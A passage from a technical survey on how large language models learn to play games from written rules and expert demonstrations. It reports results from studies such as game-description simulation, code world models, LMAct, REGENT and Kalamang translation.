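*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) studies how models interpret rules and track state without pictures or ambiguous wording. The models receive rules in the Game Description Language, a formal language that represents a game as facts, such as `(location pacman 5 3)`, and logical rules that derive new facts from old ones. A simulator can run these rules to compute the right answer exactly.

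They tested four models on 35 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at every task:

| Task | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Give the next state after a move | 95.6% |
| List all legal actions | 83.9% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% |

The drop in accuracy over five moves is roughly what small, accumulating errors would produce. If each move had an independent 95.6% chance of being right, the model would get all five right about 80% of the time. It did a little worse, but it also had to work out the starting state. Listing legal actions was hardest in games with many possible moves. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct next state 85% of the time, but a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15%.

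Even the strongest models made some basic mistakes. In a game that allows only horizontal and vertical moves, they proposed diagonal ones. The rule for legal moves requires the squares to be "adjacent", but the description defines that word elsewhere, so the models may have relied on its everyday meaning. In some versions of checkers, the models often kept facts about the white squares after the first move, although those facts should disappear because no rule carries them forward.

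Another error came from adding missing rules. The description of a trading game called farmers omits two rules that common sense would suggest: a player who buys or grows an item should lose any goods of another type they already held. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description had mistakes, it correctly pointed out the missing rules, but it applied them anyway when simulating the game. A person might do the same, and this could be helpful in everyday use, but in an unfamiliar game the model may play by the rules it expects instead of those in the manual.

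Świechowski and colleagues tested how much the models relied on familiar names by disguising the games. They kept the logic the same but replaced words such as "capture" with random strings, with numbered placeholders such as "term1", or with unrelated words such as "chair". The table gives the percentage of exactly correct states after five moves:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Unrelated words |
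|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 64 | 58 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The paper calls the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could still simulate most games without helpful names, so it was not just recalling games from its training. But GPT-OSS 120B lost about four fifths of its accuracy, which suggests that it depended heavily on what the names meant.

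Replacing the game's terms with unrelated words lowered scores the most for all four models, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. Placeholders may have been hard because names like "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse. The drop in scores also grew with the length of the game. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 9 percentage points lower after one move and 18 points lower after ten.

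### Knowing what to do and not doing it

A model can do all of this correctly, write down a good plan and then do something else. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it should leave a room through the door, which it had earlier noted was below and to the left. But it kept pressing "down" without lining up with the door, and stayed stuck. GPT-4's lapses over the wooden pickaxe in SPRING were of the same kind.

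*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tests separately whether a model knows what to do and whether it does it. The model repeatedly chooses among several actions whose average rewards it does not know. A standard strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), is to score each action by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, with larger bonuses for rarely tried actions, and then take the action with the highest score.

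The researchers asked the model Gemma 2 27B to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them. They checked the calculated values to measure knowing, and the chosen action to measure doing. The reasoning was correct for 87% of decisions, as quoted from the study in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026). But the model often picked the best action among those it had already tried, even when an untried one had a higher calculated value.

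Deb and Krishnan looked for the same gap in newer models on a longer task. The model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The prompt is a manual that explains the rules and costs but gives no strategy advice. The model can't directly see problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier as they develop, so it has to infer them from weekly reports. Each week it writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order.

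The model's skill score compares its total cost, C, with the costs of two computer policies on the same sequence of events:

skill = (C_simple − C_model) / (C_simple − C_reference)

The simple policy tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all signs of trouble. The reference policy calculates the probability of each hidden problem from the same weekly reports that the model receives, then picks the cheapest response. The skill score is 0 if the model's costs match the simple policy's and 1 if they match the reference policy's. In one episode, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model scored 0.26.

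| Model | Hidden problems it named | Mean skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but two of them did worse than a policy that detected none. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port. It then ran out of stock and still ordered nothing, because it was relying on 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the blockage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when 117 were already on the way and customers bought about 20 a week.

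These failures differ a little from Gemma's, where the model calculated the best action and then chose another. A model that recognises a blocked port may still lack a strategy for deciding how much to order, so a strategy guide might close some of the gap in STOCKTAKE. The reference policy also had the advantage of using the simulation's exact probabilities, while the models had only a verbal description.

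Some evidence suggests that the gap between models' stated beliefs and their actions is shrinking. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that for GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closes in games with two possible actions but reopens with three. It is hard to tell whether the gap also explains GPT-6 Astra's poor results on the robot tasks in *ICLWorld*, because controlling a robot is difficult in itself.

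### Extracting the rules into short skills

One remedy is to condense a long context into a short list of rules and procedures, called skills, which the model reads along with the full context. Simply asking a model to write the list helps very little. In Si and colleagues' tests on CL-bench, doing so raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 22.1% but lowered GPT-4.1's score on tasks about rule systems from 14.8% to 12.3%.

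Their method, Ctx2Skill, has the model quiz itself on the context. It runs for five rounds:

1. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes five tasks about the context, with criteria for grading the answers.
2. Another copy, the Reasoner, tries to solve them using the context and its current skills.
3. GPT-5.1 grades the answers.
4. Further copies analyse the failures, work out what the Reasoner missed and rewrite its skills. They also use the tasks it solved to help the Challenger write harder ones.

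This process needs neither human help nor the benchmark's own tasks. It raised the share of tasks solved for all three models:

| Model | No skills | Skills written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first round. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the tasks with the skills from round one, but only 14.7% with those from round five. The Reasoner's skills became too specialised as the Challenger's tasks grew more extreme. Si and colleagues therefore keep some of the easiest and hardest tasks from the quiz, test every round's skills on them and select the set of skills that does well on both.

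The quality of the skills depends on the model that writes them. GPT-4.1 did almost as well with GPT-5.1's skills (16.1%) as with its own, but GPT-4.1's skills raised GPT-5.1 only to 23.1%. This fits the idea that the skills help with finding and interpreting rules, since a model that misreads the context will write its misreadings into the skills. Part of the gain may also come from learning how GPT-5.1 grades, because it grades both the practice tasks and the benchmark. Even with the skills, GPT-5.1 failed about three quarters of the tasks.

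### Turning the rulebook into a program

Even with skills, the model must track the state and choose each move itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can avoid both tasks by writing a program and having a computer run it. A program keeps an exact record of where each piece is and carries out a correct algorithm without error.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied this idea to board and card games. Their system works as follows:

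1. It plays five games with random moves and records every state, action, list of legal moves and reward.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and these recordings, then writes the game as a Python program. The program has functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, assign rewards and check whether the game is over.
3. The system turns each recorded move into tests. For example, given the recorded state and action, the program must produce the recorded next state.
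4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program. The system keeps several versions and usually continues with one that passes many tests or has had few revisions. It stops when a version passes every test or when it has used up its allowance of model calls.
5. During play, a search algorithm uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move. This is Monte-Carlo search, the method that Branavan and colleagues used for Civilization II, except that here the simulator comes from the rulebook.

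Gemini still has to find and interpret the rules, but only once, and the tests can catch many of its mistakes. The program then tracks the state, and the search chooses the moves.

The researchers tested the system on ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. Its opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the same rules and recordings but chose its moves directly. The system won more matches than it lost in each of the five games where both players see everything. In those games it also played about as well as the same search using the game's real code, so the generated programs were good enough for the search. It matched or beat Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards.

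Games with hidden information need an extra function that estimates the hidden cards from what the player has seen. The tests are also harder to write. In the main experiments, the recordings included the hidden cards after each game, but someone learning a real card game often can't count on seeing them. Without this information, the estimates became less accurate, though the system still matched or beat Gemini.

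The method did poorly on gin rummy. After 500 model calls, the program still got about a fifth to a quarter of new test moves wrong, and its guesses about hidden cards were right only about half the time. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. The system beat Gemini anyway, but mainly because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time.

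### When a program passes every test and still loses

A program can pass the tests and still be wrong, because the tests come from recordings of random play. In the key game, for example, if five random episodes all ended in the pit, no test would check which door the key opens, and a program with the wrong door could pass.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured this problem with a small war game. He added a tie-break rule that decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without this rule could pass every test and predict more than 98% of the states that came up in its search. But a player using it won only 40.4% of games against an opponent using the correct program, compared with about half when both players used the correct program.

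The expected harm from a missing rule follows a simple formula:

danger = c × (1 − r)^N

Here c is the loss in win rate from playing without the rule, r is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the test. (1 − r)^N is the probability that none of them triggers it. Five random games would miss the tie-break rule 88% of the time, and 100 games would miss it 8% of the time.

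Larger tests can reveal that a rule is missing, but they did not lead the models to supply it. When Aguilar Martín left the tie-break rule out of the written rules, models from the GPT-5 family translated the remaining rules into code but never inferred the missing one, even when he gave them examples that showed its effect. Earlier systems such as WorldCoder, however, have built programs from recorded play. An omission in the manual can therefore carry over into the program, and a search algorithm that uses the program will then plan as if the rule did not exist.

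Testing the program on competent play is more effective than testing it on random play. In another game, a program with a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every match. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player, the test exposed the fault. That player was a search algorithm that already had the correct rules, which a learner would not have. A learner could instead compare the program's predictions with what happens in its own games and correct the program as it plays, which Lehrach and colleagues propose as a next step.

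## Learning to act from demonstrations

A manual states a game's rules but usually explains little about how good players use them. Recordings of expert play can show this. In-context imitation places one or more complete expert episodes in the prompt, followed by the unfinished current episode. The prompt ends with an observation, and the model continues the pattern by producing the next action.

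### Why actions are harder to copy than labels

When a model labels film reviews as positive or negative from examples in its prompt, a wrong label has no effect on the next review. In a game, each action changes what the player sees next, so one mistake can lead to a position that none of the demonstrations contain. The model then has no example to copy and is more likely to make further mistakes. Even if mistakes were independent, a model that picked the expert's action 98% of the time would get through 50 steps without a mistake in only 36% of episodes.

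A model that learns from demonstrations can still fail by making mistakes it cannot undo. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play unfamiliar dungeon tasks from demonstrations. On two of the tasks, the network usually chose the right action in positions that the demonstration covered, but it still scored badly because small errors led to positions from which it could not recover.

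A demonstration also shows what the expert did but not why, which is why a single win in the key game could fit two different rules. The problem is worse if the expert knows something the observations do not show, such as where an invisible key is. The expert will walk straight to the key. A model that imitates this may set off in an arbitrary direction, then treat its own first steps as evidence that the key is that way.

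### Hundreds of episodes in the prompt

Ruoss and colleagues built LMAct to test whether large numbers of demonstrations help models act. They used only tasks in which the player can see everything relevant, partly so that the experts would have no hidden knowledge. They tested eight models from late 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, three Gemini models and three from OpenAI's o1 family, which reason at length before answering.

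The prompt contained an instruction to work out the expert's policy and reproduce it in a new situation, but no description of the task or its rules. It also contained 0 to 512 demonstrations, depending on the task and how much the model could read. Only the Gemini models could take the longest prompts, which had a million tokens. Claude saw only one demonstration because of usage limits.

Each score is an average over 100 test episodes, which began from different positions than the demonstrations. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps. The models never saw their scores. If a model gave an illegal action, the harness usually replaced it with a random legal one.

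| Task | Effect of more demonstrations | Level of play |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a target on an empty grid | Gemini models improved when they received positions as coordinates; most models got worse when they received the grid as text | o1 almost perfect |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | o1-mini and o1-preview improved | Both matched the expert with 256 demonstrations |
| Chess against a very weak program | Little effect | Models lost most games |
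| Small crosswords with easy clues | Little effect for most models; two got worse | o1 and o1-preview solved nearly all |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | One or two helped most models; more made them worse | At best about half the expert's score |
| The Atari game Phoenix | One helped slightly; more did not | No better than random play |

The clearest improvements came on tasks with simple policies. On an empty grid, any step towards the target is good, and a few examples are enough to suggest this. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that 256 games probably cover many of those in a test.

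The flat results in chess and crosswords probably have other causes. The chess expert was Stockfish, which finds its moves by searching through many continuations. The demonstrations contain the chosen moves but none of the search, and a few hundred games cover almost none of the positions in a new one. The answers to one crossword are little help with the clues of the next, so the model has to rely on words it already knows.

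In Phoenix, the models tended to repeat the same action. Holding down the fire button fires only one shot, so a player that presses buttons at random shoots more often and scores more.

These results set a minimum for what the models could do, since better prompts might have raised the scores. The models are also now two years old.

### Copying an episode exactly

A model could fail at imitation because it cannot read the demonstration or find the relevant place in it. To test this, Ruoss and colleagues gave each model one demonstration and then replayed the same episode as the test. At every step, the model had to give the action the expert had taken. The replay followed the recording regardless of the model's answers.

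Most models did well on all six tasks. The main exception was o1-mini, which failed in many settings. Other models had isolated failures. For example, o1-preview had trouble copying the cheetah's long lists of numbers, and Gemini 1.5 Flash could not copy tic-tac-toe games shown as pictures.

The control makes it unlikely that most models did poorly because they could not read a demonstration or reproduce its actions, but it leaves several other explanations open. The prompt held a single episode, so the test does not show whether a model can find the most relevant of several hundred. A model could also succeed by counting steps, without recognising any position. Because the harness corrected every mistake, errors could not accumulate. The models lacked some part of the ability to apply a demonstration to a position that it does not contain.

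### When more demonstrations make play worse

Ruoss and colleagues call the decline with more demonstrations "in-context interference". In the cheetah task and on the text grids, most models still gave legal actions, but worse ones. By contrast, almost all of o1-preview's actions were illegal when it had two or more demonstrations of the grid task in coordinates, so its low score there is weak evidence of how well it chose directions.

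The study did not establish the cause, but later work on single questions suggests that prompt length alone can lower accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy rose at first as a prompt of good worked examples grew longer, then fell below what the model achieved with no examples. The paper attributes the fall to long prompts impairing reasoning and to examples distracting the model from the problem it has to solve. Both could apply to the cheetah task, where every step adds a long list of numbers to the prompt.

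The content of an example matters too, even if the example is correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) altered demonstrations while keeping them valid for the same task. Performance still dropped substantially on several tasks and with models of different families and sizes.

Adding demonstrations can also lower performance in robotics. VLA-0, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, averages 94.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. According to *ICI-VLA* (2026), simply adding relevant demonstrations to its context lowered the average to 71.5. On a second benchmark, the average fell from 34.6 to 10.7. The figures for VLA-0 alone may come from a slightly different test procedure, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

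### Demonstrations and the models of 2026

*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to LMAct, used newer models and replaced long transcripts with short videos. It tested 19 models on 342 tasks in 37 environments, including Atari games, mazes and Tetris. Each prompt contained one to four clips of human-selected play, with a caption on every frame naming the action that produced it. The clips for a task had 10 to 80 frames in total. The text covered only what a video could not show, such as hidden scoring rules and step limits.

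On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model, Seed-2.1-Pro, scored 54.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7. Humans scored 83.6 and a random player scored 14.0. The models did especially badly when they had to remember earlier frames. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.5 on tasks that a player can solve from the current frame and 42.4 on the rest, although the whole history stayed in its context. Human scores dropped much less, from 99.0 to 81.8.

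Fan and colleagues ran four models with and without the videos. When the prompt contained only basic written rules, the videos helped three of the four, by up to 7.1 points. When the prompt contained detailed rules, most of this benefit disappeared. The videos had apparently conveyed mainly the rules, which text can also supply. The researchers' review of individual episodes supports this, since the models picked up demonstrated rules far more reliably than demonstrated strategies.

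*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which the benchmark did not include, as the controller of a simulated robot. A single demonstration, either as images or as a written account, did not improve the model's overall success rate. In 150 episodes on tasks it had never completed without help, the model succeeded twice with the images and never with the written account.

One possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra already understood the tasks but could not move the robot precisely enough. This would fit its poor results on the robot tasks in *ICLWorld*, where it also understood the rules. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the format of the demonstration, the longer context or chance could also explain the result. The experiment also used only one demonstration at a time, so it does not show what GPT-6 Astra could do with hundreds.

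### Format, reasoning and relevance

A prompt can show the same position as a drawing made of text characters, a pair of coordinates or a picture, and the choice can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In LMAct's grid task, with one demonstration and no extra help, o1-mini reached the target in 92% of episodes with coordinates but only 20% with text drawings. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with text drawings (51%) than with coordinates (27%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet always succeeded with text drawings but reached the target in at most 53% of episodes with pictures. No format was best for every model, so a low score may partly reflect a format that doesn't suit the model.

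Asking a model to reason before it acts has mixed effects. In tic-tac-toe, with the legal moves listed, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average result from 0.14 to 0.34, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In the cheetah task, it cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 18.0 to 1.3. Each action in that task is a set of six numbers that control the forces on the cheetah's joints. Reasoning in words probably helps little in choosing them and may interrupt the numerical pattern the model would otherwise continue.

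LMAct's demonstrations contain only observations and actions. Another common format, ReAct, adds written thoughts between the actions, such as "I have the mug, so now I need the sink", which partly explain why the actions were taken. *CB-Agent* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such reasoning on three sets of text-based tasks. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged 64.2 with reasoning and 51.7 without it. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the difference was only 3.5 points. The agents with reasoning also wrote thoughts while doing the tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thoughts in the demonstrations.

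The usefulness of a demonstration can also change from one moment to the next. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) notes that most systems show a demonstration once, before the episode begins, although an agent may then make hundreds of decisions. It therefore treats which part to show, and when, as a separate question. A harness can make this choice by searching a library of recordings before each decision and putting only the most similar passages in the prompt.

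### Reusing an agent's own successes

Expert recordings take effort to produce, but an agent that sometimes succeeds can record its own. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, built a system that does this:

1. The library starts with a few human-written examples, 18 of them for the household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld.
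2. The agent attempts a training task. It writes a plan, then alternates between reasoning and acting.
3. Before each decision, the harness retrieves the most similar examples, six at a time in ALFWorld. It compares the current goal, plan and latest reasoning with those in the library.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the harness adds the whole trajectory, including the reasoning, to the library. It discards failures, because a failed episode does not show which of its steps were wrong.

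The model was GPT-4o-mini, and its weights did not change. The researchers then tested it on new tasks of the same kinds:

| Library | ALFWorld | Database queries | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful trajectories added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Selected trajectories from the best libraries | 93% | 82% | 69% |

In Wordcraft, the agent combines elements to make new ones. The improvement in ALFWorld was about as large as the gain from switching to GPT-4o, a stronger model that reached 88% with the human-written examples alone. Most of the benefit came early, as the agent succeeded 84% of the time after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. As the library grows, the harness retrieves each new trajectory less often, so each one affects fewer decisions.

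Some successful trajectories made the agent worse. An agent can win in spite of a bad decision, and a later agent that reads the record may repeat the decision and lose. To find such cases, Sarukkai and colleagues gave each trajectory τ a score:

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ

The sums run over the tasks for which the harness retrieved τ. For each task i, oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times the harness retrieved τ during the task. A trajectory that the harness retrieved three times in a task where the agent succeeded and once in one where it failed scores 0.75.

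The researchers built five libraries in parallel and kept only the highest-scoring trajectory for each training task. The version that did best on the first two benchmarks also periodically replaced the weakest library with a copy of the strongest. On Wordcraft, selecting trajectories without copying libraries did better, at 72%.

The score measures association, so a trajectory can score high because the harness retrieves it mainly for easy tasks. Comparing trajectories for the same training task reduces this problem, since the harness probably retrieves them in similar situations. In ALFWorld and Wordcraft, agents did better with libraries of the highest-scoring trajectories than with libraries of the lowest-scoring ones, although every trajectory in both libraries had succeeded.

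The recordings can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on them raised its score in ALFWorld by 23 points, compared with 20 points when they were placed in the prompt. Fine-tuning also helped more in Wordcraft (19 points compared with 14) but less on database queries (4 compared with 7). Either way, the method needs many practice tasks of the same kind as the test and a reliable signal of success. It helps most with new instances of a known kind of task, which are unfamiliar only in the mildest sense.

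### Turning demonstrations into a scoring rule

Even a well-chosen demonstration takes up room in the prompt, and the model still has to work out what it implies for the current decision. CB-Agent instead extracts a numerical rule from the expert's choices. Zhang and colleagues first split each demonstration into separate decisions. A decision consists of the history up to that point, the available actions and the one that the expert chose. The program then fits a list of numbers α, which they call a concept, so that the following formula gives the expert's choices a high probability:

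P(a | x) ∝ Q(a | x) · exp(α · φ(x, a))

Here x is the history and a is a possible action. Q(a | x) is the language model's own probability for the action, adjusted for the action's length. φ(x, a) is a list of features that the program computes from the model's internal activity as the model reads the history and the action. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1.

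The concept determines how much each feature counts for or against an action. If α is zero, the formula returns the model's own preferences. Because the features depend on the history, the same concept can count for opening a drawer at one moment and against it at another.

The program fits only α, and the language model's weights stay fixed. A penalty on large values of α keeps the program from fitting a handful of choices too closely. Each type of task has one concept, based on two demonstrations in ALFWorld and ten in TextWorld and ScienceWorld. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced the demonstrations.

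During play, the model still reads demonstrations in its prompt when it writes its thoughts and decides whether to act. The formula then selects the action using a prompt without demonstrations. In TextWorld and ALFWorld, the environment lists the possible actions. In ScienceWorld, the model proposes several, so the formula can't select a good action that the model didn't propose.

| Model | Average, ReAct | Average, CB-Agent | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, CB-Agent with α = 0 | ALFWorld, CB-Agent |
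|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 66.6 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.5 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 66.4 | 81.3 |

Of the nine methods compared, CB-Agent had the highest average at every model size, and the highest score in both TextWorld and ScienceWorld. It did not lead in ALFWorld, where the best methods scored between 79.1 and 84.3 by explicitly tracking the goal and the current state.

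On ALFWorld, fitting the concept raised the scoring formula's results by 6 to 15 points. But without the concept, the formula did worse than ordinary ReAct with two of the three models, so part of the gain only made up for this loss. With the concept, the formula improved on ReAct by 0, 6 and 3 points across the three models.

CB-Agent can also be combined with Reflexion, in which an agent writes comments on a failed attempt and reads them before trying again. With two attempts per task, adding CB-Agent raised Reflexion's success rate in ALFWorld by 4.5 to 7.5 points. However, the formula needs the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide.

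### Training networks to learn from demonstrations

General language models learn to imitate as a by-product of training on text. Researchers have also trained much smaller networks on game recordings specifically so that they can learn new games from demonstrations. These networks are transformers, like large language models, but they take game states as input and output actions.

Raparthy and colleagues found that the arrangement of the training data is crucial. Earlier networks were usually trained on one episode at a time, which did not teach them to use information from other episodes. The researchers instead put several expert episodes from the same task in each training sequence, including at least two from the same level, meaning the same layout. The network could then use one episode to predict the expert's actions in another.

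They first compared the two arrangements on one pair of tasks from MiniHack, a collection of dungeon games. Both networks trained on 100,000 levels of a game about finding a way through rooms, then received one demonstration of a labyrinth. The network that had trained on several episodes at a time averaged 0.78, and the other averaged −0.32.

In the main experiments, one network trained on 12 MiniHack tasks and played 4 new ones. Another trained on 12 games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, and played 4 others. The new games had different goals, rules and graphics but the same set of actions. Performance generally improved with more demonstrations in the context, up to the maximum of seven, unlike in most of LMAct.

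However, the demonstrations came from the level that the network had to play, so it did not have to apply them to a new layout. The game added some variation by sometimes repeating the previous action instead of the one the network chose. A program that looked up the current state in the demonstration and copied the expert's action did worse than the network on MiniHack, because it had no action to copy in states outside the demonstration.

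Such random variation also helped in training, because it made episodes in the same level differ slightly, so the network had to learn what to do in similar but not identical states. If every episode in a level is identical, the network can predict perfectly by copying. More data helped up to about 30,000 levels, larger networks up to about 30 million parameters, and more kinds of task up to about eight.

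The network sometimes scored well on a new task without relying on the demonstration. On two large mazes where it scored well, it often chose different actions from the expert in the same states. It had trained on a smaller maze and was probably using what it learned there. On two other tasks, including one that involved crossing lava, it neither followed the demonstration nor scored well.

*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) begins with an even simpler method, Retrieve and Play, which finds the demonstrated state closest to the current one and repeats the expert's action. Without any training, this method matched or beat large networks trained on many environments when tested on unfamiliar games and robot tasks, which shows how poorly those networks adapted.

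REGENT combines this method with a trained network. At each step, it retrieves the 19 closest demonstrated states and gives them to the network along with the expert's actions. It then mixes two policies:

π = e^(−λd) · π_copy + (1 − e^(−λd)) · π_network

Here d is the distance from the current state to the closest demonstrated one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 10. If the states are identical, REGENT copies the expert. Copying has a weight of 37% at a distance of 0.1 and only 5% at 0.3. Without this mixture, the system played unfamiliar games no better than random play.

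REGENT's main version trained on 100,000 steps of expert play from each of 145 environments. It did better on new Atari games and robot-arm tasks than JAT, a larger network, even when JAT had trained on five to ten times as much data and the researchers had fine-tuned it on the new demonstrations. A separate version for Procgen, with about a third as many parameters as Raparthy and colleagues' network, also outperformed that network.

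The demonstrations still had to be plentiful. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers supplied between 25 and 100 episodes, and for each Atari game at least 10,000 recorded states. Sridhar and colleagues also proved a limit on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert in games with a fixed list of actions:

shortfall ≤ min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λD))}

H is the number of steps in an episode, and D is the greatest distance from any possible state to its nearest demonstrated state. H is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can spoil all the steps after it. If the demonstrations cover every state, D is zero and REGENT matches the expert.

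The guarantee is weak in practice. In an episode of 100 steps, it improves on the trivial limit H only if D is below about 0.001. It does fit the pattern of the results, in which more demonstrations usually helped and long episodes caused trouble. All methods did badly on two Atari games with episodes about ten times as long as those of Pong. REGENT also struggled to control simulated robots with unfamiliar bodies.

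Training a network only to imitate does little to make it play better than the examples it sees. To address this, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on many separate tasks and saved everything each agent did, from its first attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the recorded agents improve over time, the transformer has to produce slightly better play than its context contains in order to predict accurately.

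One of their environments resembles the key game, but the key and the door are both invisible. The player knows only its own position on a 9 × 9 grid and receives a reward for finding each object. The two objects can be placed in 6,561 combinations of positions, and the network was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. When tested on mostly new combinations with its weights fixed, it explored, found the objects and came close to the best possible play over many episodes. A network trained only on expert episodes did not learn this way in most of the environments.

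The two networks also used demonstrations differently. In a simpler version with one invisible goal, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with recordings of weak, average or good play. The network trained on expert episodes improved slightly at most, then stayed near the level of the recordings. The network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect, and got there faster with better recordings.

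The network needed two to four episodes in its context to do this, so that it could compare one attempt with the next. That was practical because the episodes lasted only 20 to 50 steps. The transfer was also narrower than in Raparthy and colleagues' experiments. The network learned where rewards were in new versions of an environment it had trained on, but did not have to learn a new game.

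## How instructions and demonstrations differ in their effect on a model

Few experiments test manuals and demonstrations separately on the same tasks, which a fair comparison requires. *V-ICAL Bench* came close. In its tests, video demonstrations lost most of their value once the prompt contained detailed written rules.

### Manuals and expert play in the same games

*TextAtari* tests each kind of help on the same 23 Atari games. A program reads the game's memory and writes out details such as the positions of objects and the score as sentences, so the model does not have to interpret a picture. The researchers tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, under four conditions:

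| Condition | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Basic | A synopsis of the game, how it ends, the legal actions and the current state |
| Obscured | The same, but with "item" in place of nouns such as "ghost" and "ball" in the description of the state |
| Manual | The basic prompt and a summary of the game's manual, at most 300 tokens long |
| Expert play | The basic prompt and about 400 tokens from one episode by a trained agent, with every tenth state and action |

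Manuals and expert play improved scores more consistently than anything else in the study, and the average gain was more than 100%. The paper gives this figure for both kinds of help together, and plots the separate conditions for each game without summarising them in numbers. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to review their mistakes after each episode, had no consistent benefit.

The models still reached less than 10% of human performance in more than 90% of scenarios. Doubling a score of 2%, for example, raises it by only 2 percentage points.

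The design probably also understates what each kind of help can do. The basic prompt already explained the game briefly, and the models' training data probably covered famous games like Pong, so the manual could add less than it would for an unfamiliar game. The expert demonstrations left out nine of every ten steps, so a model could see where the expert had been but not the full sequence of actions that took it there.

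### A grammar book as a manual

The distinction between rules and examples is clearer in a dispute about translation. Translation has no environment that responds to actions, but a grammar book resembles a manual, and its translated sentences resemble demonstrations.

In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a recently documented language that the models had not seen in training, and asked them to translate. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in a translation with those in a correct one. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results for translation into Kalamang. The original system scored 45.8, and a human linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google later put the entire book in the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which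 scored 59.1.

The models seemed to have learned a language by reading its rules. But the book also contains more than a thousand translated sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, therefore split it in two. One part held the translated sentences and word pairs, and the other held the grammatical explanations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences in each direction:

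| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same sentences, reformatted, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
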